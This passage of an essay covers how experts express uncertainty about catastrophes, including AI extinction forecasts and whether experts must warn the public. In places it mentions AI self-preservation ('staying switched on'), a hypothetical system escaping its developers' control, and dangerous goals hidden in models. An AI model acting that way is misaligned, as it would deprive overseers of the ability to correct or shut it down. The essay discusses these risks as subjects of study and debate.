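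A climate scientist writing on RealClimate in 2019 argued that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, rather than a tendency to shade estimates downwards. The 2007 range fits that explanation at least as well, because the IPCC left out the ice that it could not model. Scientists who shade their estimates downwards should raise them, whereas scientists who omit what they cannot calculate should keep the calculated figure and describe the missing part beside it. Describing the missing part is the safer remedy, because it does no harm even if the real problem is shading. The three papers are also not independent assessments of the IPCC, because Michael Oppenheimer is an author of all of them.

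### Probability words, and confidence as a separate matter

Experts who dislike giving numbers often use words instead. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk communication, describes a famous failure of this approach. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to the phrase. Their answers ranged from 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) to 4 to 1 (an 80% chance).

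Fischhoff also describes a survey from October 2005, when experts feared that H5N1 bird flu would begin to spread efficiently between people. Most of the public health specialists put the chance of this within three years at around 10%. Technology experts who were about to meet them gave higher figures, probably because they had noticed the specialists' alarm and assumed that the spread was likely. The specialists were alarmed because they expected the disease to kill about 15% of those infected, so even a 10% chance was serious. Listeners cannot tell a likely danger from an unlikely but terrible one unless they are told the probability.

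Some words for probability have a stable meaning. When the CIA compared how analysts and policymakers understood such words, over 90% of each group placed "almost certainly" within ten percentage points of 90%. The most common reading of "possibly" was 50%, but only about half of the analysts came within ten points of that.

Official vocabularies are meant to solve this problem by tying each word to a range of probabilities. In 2007 the IPCC's working groups on physical science and on impacts treated uncertainty differently, as IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, notes in *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface*. A later IPCC guidance note gave all the working groups a common language. American intelligence analysts follow *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The table shows the directive's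 terms beside the IPCC's. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty*, a 2014 paper by the lawyer Michael Traynor, includes the lower half of the IPCC's scale.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

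The IPCC and ICD 203 scales define the same words differently, so a 15% chance is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. Neither scale distinguishes between risks below 1%, where many catastrophic risks lie. The IPCC uses one term for all of them, whether the chance is one in 200 or one in 200 million, and ICD 203 has no term for them. An expert therefore has to give a number to convey how likely such a risk is.

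Even a defined term can mislead people who do not look up the definition. The sea-level chapter of the IPCC's 2013 report gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise, meaning that the rise had about a 66% probability of falling within it. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the range without an IPCC author's help. Four treated it as a 90% range, one as a range of at least 66%, and none as intended. Planners who treated it as a 90% range would have thought a rise above it much less likely than the IPCC did.

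The likelihood of an event is a separate question from the quality of the evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses and another has never been tossed. You might give each a 50% chance of landing heads next time, but a run of ten heads should change your estimate only for the untested coin. The IPCC therefore reports likelihood and confidence separately. Confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree. ICD 203 likewise requires analysts to state both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement.

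People easily confuse how likely an event is with how confident analysts are in their assessment of it. National Intelligence University researchers found that senior officials struggled when analysts put both in one sentence, and ICD 203 requires analysts to separate them. The confusion is dangerous when the event is a possible catastrophe. "We have low confidence that this system could cause mass deaths" sounds reassuring, but it may only mean that hardly anyone has studied the risk.

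In 2021 the IPCC took several probability distributions for sea-level rise, each from a different method of modelling the ice, and reported the span from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd. One set of ranges covered the processes that scientists understood moderately well. A wider, low-confidence set added the poorly understood ones, which the 2007 total had left out. The IPCC also warned in words that, if emissions were high, these processes could add more than a metre by 2100.

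### What surveys of AI experts have found

In discussions of AI risk, a person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Published estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the probability effectively zero.

Surveys can show how common such views are, but each asks about a different event. The best-known figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in 2023 by its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, spent months trying to change one another's minds and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their views. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard the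 tournament as the best exercise of its kind. They give its results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The table compares those results with a 2023 forecast reported by The Irish Times (2026) and a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

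| Who answered | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3%; middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38%; top quarter 1% or more |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
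| AI experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The experts behind the last figure were answering a much broader question, so it does not show a sharp rise in alarm since 2022. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, rating the severity of those within their own expertise. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. In tournaments where the threshold was about 800 million deaths, forecasters gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A journalist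 would therefore be badly wrong to report the Delphi study's figure of 21.5% as the chance of doom.

Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief and warn that small changes to the definitions could push a risk above or below 10%. Their interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how far the panel's 21.5% average might move with a different sample of similar experts. It does not allow for the possibility that such experts are all mistaken in the same way. An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 9.9%, which none of them believes.

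The study's most useful result may be how much the experts' estimates depended on efforts to reduce the risks. When the experts imagined governments and companies making pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, their estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 21% to 12% for cyberattacks and weapons. A forecast that ignores such efforts therefore omits something these experts think would nearly halve the danger.

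*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. The 111 replies fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs", and thought others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group expected advanced AI to behave like an agent with drives of its own, including self-preservation. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

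The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field infers that communication should begin with such concepts. That may be sensible, but we can't conclude from the survey that learning the concepts makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, and nine in ten of the people Field emailed never answered. The survey is therefore more useful for describing two ways of thinking about AI than for estimating how many experts think in each way.

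### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as other drivers in the same city, but extinction by AI has no reference class. We can learn little from the industrial revolution or the extinction of other animals about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny figure, but it would cover only the risk from today's systems, not from the future ones that worry people.

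Astronomers can use theory to estimate how often large asteroids should hit, based on thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a tested theory of this kind for technology and government. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record could not make up for the missing method. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below ε = 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this floor affects only one forecast in a hundred. Under a common scoring rule, the average difference between the two forecasters' scores is of the order of ε², while the noise in their averages shrinks only as 1/√*N* over *N*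 forecasts. Telling them apart therefore takes something like 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

That number applies when the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If every question concerns an event with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A forecasting institute could therefore test people's skill at forecasting rare events, though only over many years, and nobody knows whether that skill would carry over to forecasting extinction. The first objection, that there are no similar cases to learn from, is the stronger one.

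Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting it. This bias is the reverse of the one Brysse and colleagues found among climate scientists, and it is just as hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that before a government restricts what citizens may do, it owes them a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch is not one.

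When AI as Normal Technology reissued the essay in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor added a preface clarifying the limits of their criticism. They want policymakers to understand that no validated method produced these numbers. They do not expect forecasters to stop, or accuse them of trying to mislead anyone. They also do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and considers it extremely valuable.

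Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion from the spread of the estimates. She told The Irish Times in September 2026 that predictions are guesses, not facts, and has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". Some of the spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. The 30.5% and the 0.38% that the newspaper sets side by side refer to different disasters, with deadlines a century apart. But the AI experts of 2022 also disagreed widely when they answered the same question, so the spread still supports her argument, though less strongly. Véliz nevertheless thinks that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is also a judgement about probability. She also claims that attention to these forecasts raises the risk, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to those who promise safety. That is plausible,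 but she offers no evidence that it has happened.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to the 2024 essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Hickman's best point is that Narayanan and Kapoor have estimates of their own. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. A reader commenting on their essay similarly objected that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

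A government deciding whether to restrict a technology has to judge how likely a catastrophe is, even if it declines to name a probability. As with Jeffrey's vaccine batch, the probability that justifies acting depends on the stakes. A restriction that causes a loss of 1 unit and would avert a loss of 1,000 is worth having if the probability of the larger loss is above about 0.1%. A government that weighs losses in this way and rejects the restriction is acting as if the probability were lower.

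Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, as doctors knew that smoking was harmful before they could say how harmful. They add that governments can choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. Such policies are the obvious place to start where they exist. But some decisions offer no such option, including one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples, whether to let a company release the full workings of a powerful model. A minister who permits the release has made a judgment about the risk.

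Hickman's evidence that forecasts can be useful is weaker. In December 2021, when newspapers were contradicting one another, Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on the 24th. This was impressive, but wars have many precedents and this question was settled within months. It is little evidence of how well the same people can estimate the chance of an extinction that has no precedent and may be decades away.

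So the critics are right that a p(doom) lacks the authority of an insurer's figure, and that nobody should use it in a cost-benefit calculation as though it had been measured. But that is not a reason for experts to withhold their numbers. Replacing "10%" with "a serious concern" makes an expert's opinion harder to challenge without adding any evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to explain the process and the evidence behind each figure, which is close to what Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer ask of scientists.

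### Rewriting "a 10% chance of doom"

Suppose an AI researcher tells a legislator that there is "a 10% chance of doom". The legislator cannot tell what would happen, by when, or why the researcher thinks so. The researcher could make the statement usable by adding six things.

A researcher who gives a probability of "doom" might mean extinction, the permanent loss of human control or a million deaths. Suppose the researcher means human extinction caused by AI.

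The annual risk implied by the 10% depends on the time span it covers. If it covers the 74 years up to the end of 2100 and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)⁷⁴ = 0.9, so *r* is about 0.14%. If it covers the four years up to the end of 2030, as in a warning that an Anthropic researcher gave in September 2026, the annual risk is about 2.6%, or 18 times as high. This example assumes that the 10% covers the period up to the end of 2100.

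A researcher who estimates the likelihood of an AI catastrophe has to say what the forecast assumes about future safety work and regulation. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an asteroid's path does not depend on us, so astronomers can estimate the danger first and discuss countermeasures afterwards. AI, by contrast, exists only because people build it, and companies make it more controllable partly to sell it.

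The researcher should say that the estimate is based only on an argument, without statistics or a tested theory to support it. Alongside this, the researcher should state their confidence in a separate sentence.

In the 2022 tournament, an estimate of 10% would have been near the 75th percentile among AI experts, while the 75th percentile among superforecasters was 1%. The comparison is rough because those estimates are four years old and the forecasters did not assume the researcher's conditions.

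If researchers say in advance what evidence would change their estimate, others can hold them to it and check whether their numbers are consistent. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, since a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. The error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted it if this person had only said "very unlikely".

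The researcher might then write:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 if companies keep building more capable systems and governments add no new controls. This is a personal judgement, based on the argument that developers cannot yet reliably check what a system will do once it is more capable than they are, and that competition pushes them to go ahead anyway. I have low confidence in the figure and could not show that 3% or 20% was wrong. In a 2022 tournament, half of the AI experts gave less than 3%, and half of a group of skilled forecasters gave less than 0.4%. I would double my estimate if a system escaped its developers' control and they could not shut it down for weeks. I would halve it if independent teams could reliably find dangerous goals that others had hidden in a model.

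The legislator can now ask about the argument, consult someone who said 0.4%, or ask which controls would lower the figure. Most people will hear only the first sentence, just as they remembered only Hansen's "99 percent". That sentence therefore has to contain the event, the date and the conditions as well as the number.

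## Whether experts are obliged to inform the public

The researcher in that example told one legislator. Even if they worded the forecast well, it is a separate question whether they are also obliged to share it with everyone it concerns.

The question is whether a specialist who has good reason to think that a technology could cause a catastrophe must tell the people at risk that the danger exists, how serious it is and how strong the evidence is. Good reason means evidence that has survived as much checking as time allowed and that other competent people would take seriously, even if it falls short of proof. The duty does not extend to technical details that could help someone cause the catastrophe. Other obligations, such as a promise of confidentiality, can outweigh the duty, so an expert who has it may still be right to stay silent in a particular case. The hardest question is whether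 the expert must tell everyone at risk or only an authority that could deal with the danger.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, had to decide whether to warn others about its dangers. Their committee, chaired by the physicist James Franck, described itself in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945) as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". The scientists argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the report. They also argued that using the bomb on Japan without warning would start an arms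 race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The scientists wrote that they felt a duty to raise these problems, but they raised them only with the government. Their report was stamped SECRET and addressed to a committee that Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to consider atomic energy. Yet much of their argument concerned the public. Recent polls had found that Americans would disapprove of using poison gas even if it shortened the war with Japan, and the scientists doubted that an informed public would support using the bomb. They wanted the government to take account of public opinion after a demonstration, but they did not propose to inform the public themselves.

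Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him falsely that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant, and Stimson may never have seen it. Stimson's committee had already decided on 1 June to recommend using the bomb without warning. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the scientists had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also argued that unless someone used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

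Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, later recalled feeling that the scientists were "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". A petition to President Truman also failed, although 69 people signed it in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, another Manhattan Project site. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, writes in his Nation essay *Hiroshima Day* that the project's director, General Leslie Groves, deliberately held the petition back until after the bombing.

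In a 1971 letter to the New York Times, which Ellsberg quotes, Rabinowitch described lying awake at night thinking about revealing the plan to the American people through a newspaper. He added, "I feel I would have been right if I had done so," and Ellsberg agrees. None of the worried scientists went to the press, and anyone who had would have faced severe penalties, according to Raw Story's *The untold story of the only A-bomb whistleblower OC Brewster*.

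In October 1945, when the bomb was no longer secret, Rabinowitch and a colleague argued in *Life* magazine that scientists were morally obliged to warn the public as well as policymakers. Most readers first saw the Franck Report in May 1946, after Manhattan Project officials had censored it. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that some of the cuts had no technical justification. In one deleted sentence, the scientists expressed fear that an unannounced attack might lead other nations to see the United States as another Germany.

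Telling an authority was not enough here. The message probably never reached Stimson, who could have acted on it, and even if he had read every page, Americans would still have known nothing about a decision their government was making in their name. Reporting to a minister can satisfy a duty to prevent harm, but if the public has its own claim to the information, the report is not enough unless the minister passes it on. Whether the public has such a claim depends on why experts have a duty at all.

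### Five arguments for a duty

People have defended a duty to inform on five different grounds, and some of them support telling the public much more strongly than others. The simplest argument treats a warning as a kind of rescue:

1. If you can prevent grave harm to other people at small cost to yourself, you ought to do so.
2. Telling people about a possible catastrophe can help to prevent it.
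3. Speaking costs the expert little.
4. So the expert ought to tell them.

Few people would reject the first premise, which explains why a passer-by should pull a drowning child out of a pond even if it ruins their shoes. The second looks doubtful because one expert's statement rarely changes much, but high stakes can make up for that. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, that it would kill a million people, and that speaking has one chance in 10,000 of preventing it. Speaking would then save an average of 0.05 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 5 lives, which is worth a good deal of inconvenience. But those inputs are guesses, and multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms raises the problem of Pascal's mugging again.

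The rescue argument also does not require experts to inform the public in particular. If a regulator can fix a fault and the public cannot, the expert should tell the regulator. The third premise is false when speaking requires a great sacrifice, as it was for Rabinowitch, who risked prison.

Another argument appeals to the expert's role:

1. The public pays for much of experts' training and research, and defers to their judgement, so that their knowledge will serve it.
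2. People who accept support on those terms owe the service in return.
3. Warning of a catastrophe is among the most valuable services an expert can provide.
4. So experts owe the public such warnings.

The second premise is the weak one. Few scientists ever agreed to these terms, and people don't generally think that an accountant who went to a state university owes the public lifelong warnings about fraud. The argument applies best to experts who still rely on the public's deference. Someone who goes on television as an authority on AI to describe its benefits can hardly say that its dangers are for others to discuss. The argument is much weaker when applied to a privately funded researcher who has never sought an audience.

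The argument from consent concerns the people who create a risk:

1. People are entitled not to have others impose a serious risk on them without their agreement.
2. Nobody can agree to a risk they do not know about.
3. Those who build and release a potentially catastrophic technology impose such a risk.
4. So they must at least tell the people they put at risk.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift and offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström, writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, observes that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake. Häggström puts the risk from AI development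 in double-digit percentages, which many experts would dispute, but the argument depends only on the risk being serious.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would tolerate in exchange for advanced AI, and gives 2% as his own. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Another problem is that Aaronson can accept a 2% risk only on his own behalf.

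Taken literally, the first premise would forbid almost everything. For example, making toast slightly raises the chance that a fire will kill your neighbour, and you do not ask permission. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff, 2012) calls this the "problem of paralysis", since nearly every activity puts other people at some risk and nobody can have a workable right against all of it. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) considers saving the right either by limiting it to risks above a threshold or by accepting that it is not absolute. A risk of killing everyone could be serious even at a very low probability. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, although he is wary of relying on such calculations alone.

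Even with a threshold, consent remains a problem. Giving everyone at risk a veto would let one person stop any project that affects the whole world. Without a veto, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, individuals cannot opt out, so it is inappropriate to speak of informed consent. Häggström therefore calls for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he found that neither condition held.

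These difficulties count against a right to refuse a risk much more than against a right to know about it, because telling people does not stop a project or give anyone a veto. Disclosure does carry burdens, and nobody should have to announce every trivial risk, but the threshold for telling people can be far lower than the threshold for needing their permission. The duty falls on whoever imposes the risk. An academic who only studies AI does not impose the risk, so under this argument they have at most a reason to speak when the developers will not.

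The argument from self-government applies more widely:

1. Citizens are entitled to govern themselves in matters that gravely affect them.
2. They cannot do so if only a few people know the relevant facts.
3. So those who know the facts must make them available, unless there is a strong public reason for secrecy.

This argument best explains Rabinowitch's regret. He thought Americans deserved to know what their government was about to do, and they would have deserved to know even if most of them had approved. Telling Stimson could not satisfy the public's claim to know. But citizens can also authorise officials to keep secrets, and during the war most Americans probably would have. It is easier to assume they would have permitted secrecy about the bomb's design than about the decision to begin a new kind of warfare, though Rabinowitch could not have revealed that decision without alerting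 Japan.

The argument also applies only within a country's borders. The inhabitants of Hiroshima had more at stake than any American voter but could not vote in American elections. People in Kenya have no say in what Californians allow an AI company to do. The argument from consent covers both groups because it depends on who bears the risk, not on who can vote.

The last argument applies only to people who help to create the danger:

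1. People who help to create a danger must take reasonable steps to stop it from hurting others, even at some cost to themselves.
2. Warning those at risk is often the cheapest of these steps.
3. So people who help to create a danger ought to warn others, even where the cost would excuse a bystander.

A driver who spills oil on a bend has to stop and warn the traffic behind. A driver who merely notices the oil should also do something, but is less to blame for hurrying on to an important appointment. Franck and colleagues reasoned similarly that scientists had once been able to disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but could no longer do so because the dangers of nuclear power were so much greater.

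Employees on a project with thousands of staff still have this duty, even if each person contributes almost nothing. A small share may reduce how much each of them has to sacrifice, but if it removed the duty entirely, nobody would be responsible for any danger that took enough people to create. Resigning does not end the duty either, just as the first driver cannot end it by driving away.

### What professional codes require

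Professional bodies have turned some of these ideas into rules, but the rules mostly concern reporting to employers and authorities. These bodies include the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which publishes a code for American engineers, the IEEE, which represents electrical and computer engineers, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which represents computing professionals.

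| Code | Operative words | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE | "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate" | Employer or client, and an authority |
| IEEE | "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" | Not stated |
| ACM | "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm" | Leaders first; if they do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle |

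The NSPE duty applies only after someone has overruled an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property. Under the code, engineers "may" publicly express technical opinions that they are competent to give, but are not required to. They "shall not" disclose confidential information without consent unless the code itself requires it, and the only disclosure this exception clearly covers is a report to an authority. An engineer could reasonably infer that the duty to hold public safety "paramount" requires a public warning once every authority has failed, but the code does not state this.

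The IEEE wording is broader because it covers anything that "might" endanger the public, even if nobody has overruled the engineer. But it does not say whom to tell, so a member could satisfy it with a memo to the company's safety office. IEEE members also agree to improve society's understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems", which commits them to public education more than to warning about a particular danger.

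The version of the ACM code that Simon Fraser University reproduces gives members a similar duty to foster public awareness of computing and its consequences. The code also calls for "extraordinary" care in finding and reducing the risks of machine-learning systems, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*. But the ACM cautions that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". It treats whistleblowing as a last resort and leaves members to judge when they have reached that point.

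Members who follow these rules can still lose their jobs. Salvador Castro, a medical electronics engineer, found a potentially fatal flaw in an infant incubator. His employer, Air-Shields, could have fixed it cheaply but chose not to. When Castro threatened to tell the US Food and Drug Administration, Air-Shields fired him, according to *Engineering Ethics*. He had threatened to tell only a regulator, as the NSPE code prescribes. In 2001 an IEEE society gave him an award and promised to support his case in court.

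Some scientists have wanted a professional oath instead. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested one in 1968, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, took up the idea in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture in 1995. The version he later endorsed includes the promise "I will not use my education for any purpose intended to harm human beings". That promise restricts what scientists do but doesn't require them to warn anyone. Many scientists have resisted oaths. The physicist Irving Lerch attributes some of this resistance to memories of the 1950s, when American scholars had to swear oaths meant to root out socialism.

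In 2007 David King, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, presented the code that comes closest to stating a duty to speak. Under it, scientists should not knowingly mislead others about scientific matters, "or allow others to be misled". An expert who knows a system is dangerous and hears a company describe it as safe would therefore have to say something. But the rule would not apply where nobody had made a false statement and the public knew nothing, as in 1945.

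Codes of research integrity also don't specify when scientists must inform the public. Desmond found that the leading documents of 11 European countries call for honesty in communication with the public, and proposed adding a passage on expert advice. This passage would guide scientists on how to speak but would not specify when they are obliged to do so.

Engineers have good reason to take a concern to an authority first, because one worried engineer may be wrong and an authority can check the claim. This works for bridges and incubators because an independent regulator understands them and can order changes. It works much less well when nobody outside the company can evaluate the danger, or when the authority is running the project, as the US government was with the atomic bomb in 1945.

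### Reasons for staying silent

Weak evidence is a good reason for an expert to check a claim before making it public, and Marsden's asteroid announcement shows what can happen otherwise. But once the expert has checked as far as possible, weak evidence is a reason to describe it as weak, not to withhold it. Häggström quotes two examples of experts acknowledging uncertainty. The physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere concluded that further work was "highly desirable". In 2023, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of replicating itself and gathering resources without human help, and that more research was needed to characterise such risks. Häggström's point is that both projects went ahead anyway. But outsiders could object in OpenAI's case because it published its doubts, whereas the physicists' doubts stayed secret for decades.

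Like Price, Häggström puts the burden of proof on whoever says the risk is small. Before a release, that is the developer. If that is right, a developer cannot excuse its silence by pointing out that nobody has proved the danger. The public would want to know that there is no good evidence either way.

A second complaint is that the duty is too demanding. Experts have jobs and families, and a conscientious one could spend a whole career issuing warnings. But informing the public doesn't require constant campaigning. One clear, accessible statement may be enough, and after that an expert need only answer questions and correct mistakes. The complaint is much stronger for people who could lose their livelihood or freedom by making even one statement. They may still have to act, particularly if they helped to create the danger, but it is unfair to rely on their heroism when employers and governments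 could make speaking safer.

Experts may also stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. If 100 experts know of a danger and each has a 1% chance of speaking out, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Experts can partly solve this problem and share the burden by making a joint statement, as the signers of the 1945 petition tried to do. Sometimes others have already spoken. Thousands of researchers have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so one more signature adds little. But an expert who has new evidence cannot leave it to others, because nobody else can report it.

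The public can usually act on the information, although others say it cannot. People can vote, protest, refuse to work on a project or make their own preparations. Franck and colleagues were confident that once Americans understood nuclear weapons, they would support all attempts to make their use impossible. That was too optimistic, but it shows that the scientists considered public support useful. The argument from self-government does not depend on the outcome, because citizens are entitled to the facts even if they then make a poor decision or fail to change anything.

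With AI, the most serious worry is that a warning may speed up a race. Anyone who says that a technology could destroy a country also says that it is powerful, and rivals may conclude that they need it. The Franck Report argues similarly that if an international agreement looked unlikely, even a harmless demonstration of the atomic bomb might be a mistake, because other nations would otherwise have to proceed on guesswork, not knowing whether the bomb worked. By the same reasoning, a newspaper story about the bomb in June 1945 could have done harm.

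How much a warning encourages rivals depends on what they already know. Ellsberg recalls that popular magazines had discussed uranium bombs during the war, and that his ninth-grade teacher set the class an essay on them in 1944. But the Americans' near success was still secret, and a warning would have revealed it. AI companies, by contrast, advertise what their models can do, so competitors learn little from a warning about a published capability. If the danger comes from a capability unknown to outsiders, the expert has good reason to approach a government first and to keep any public statement general. That could justify a delay, but hardly permanent silence, especially as secrecy did not prevent the nuclear arms race.

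### Whether people are better off not knowing

The remaining objection is that knowledge of a catastrophic risk would only frighten people. Desmond calls communication paternalistic when the speaker leaves out relevant information, believes the listeners could not interpret or act on it properly, and wants to do them good. Most of us would forgive concert organisers who clear a burning hall without mentioning the fire, even though they meet all three conditions.

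Several features of the concert make it acceptable to hide the fire from the crowd. The organisers know that everyone should leave, a stampede is a real and immediate danger, and the crowd will learn the truth within minutes. Most importantly, the organisers still tell people to leave, so nobody loses the chance to escape. We would judge them very differently if they kept the band playing and hoped the fire would go out.

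Suppose Desmond's physicist plays down the radiation leak to prevent panic instead of warning the neighbours. The neighbours lose the chance to close their windows or take their children elsewhere. The physicist is also weighing the harm from the radiation against the harm from a panic that may never happen, and nobody has measured either. Desmond warns that experts can easily overestimate how dangerous the public's reaction would be.

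A possible AI catastrophe is more like the leak than the fire. Experts do not agree on what everyone should do, so they cannot give an instruction like "please leave the hall". The danger may develop over years, while people choose governments, careers and investments based on what they have heard. Experts who stayed silent would have to do so for just as long, and they would be influencing all those choices without anyone's knowledge. Whether warnings cause panic is an empirical question, but merely fearing that they might is a poor reason for an expert to conceal the risk.

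The objection to informing the public is strongest if the catastrophe is certain and nobody can prevent it, since a warning would then cause dread without protecting anyone. Many people would still want to know, if only to spend the remaining time differently, though others would not. No public announcement can suit both groups, but people can at least try to avoid news they don't want, while they have no way to find out what experts have hidden. In any case, nobody working on AI risk has grounds to be certain that a catastrophe is unavoidable.

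### An academic, an employee and an adviser

An academic who studies AI risk, has no connection with any developer and knows only what is already in print has not helped to create any danger and imposes no risk on anyone. The academic's duty to inform the public is therefore weak and shared with everyone else in the field. An occasional public lecture, or an honest answer when a journalist calls, would satisfy it. The duty becomes about as strong as it ever gets if the academic discovers a serious danger that nobody else has noticed, because speaking then takes little effort and nobody else can do it. Even then, the first step may be a private message to the developer. The duty also becomes stronger, though less so, if a company makes a false claim about safety that only a few specialists can recognise as false.

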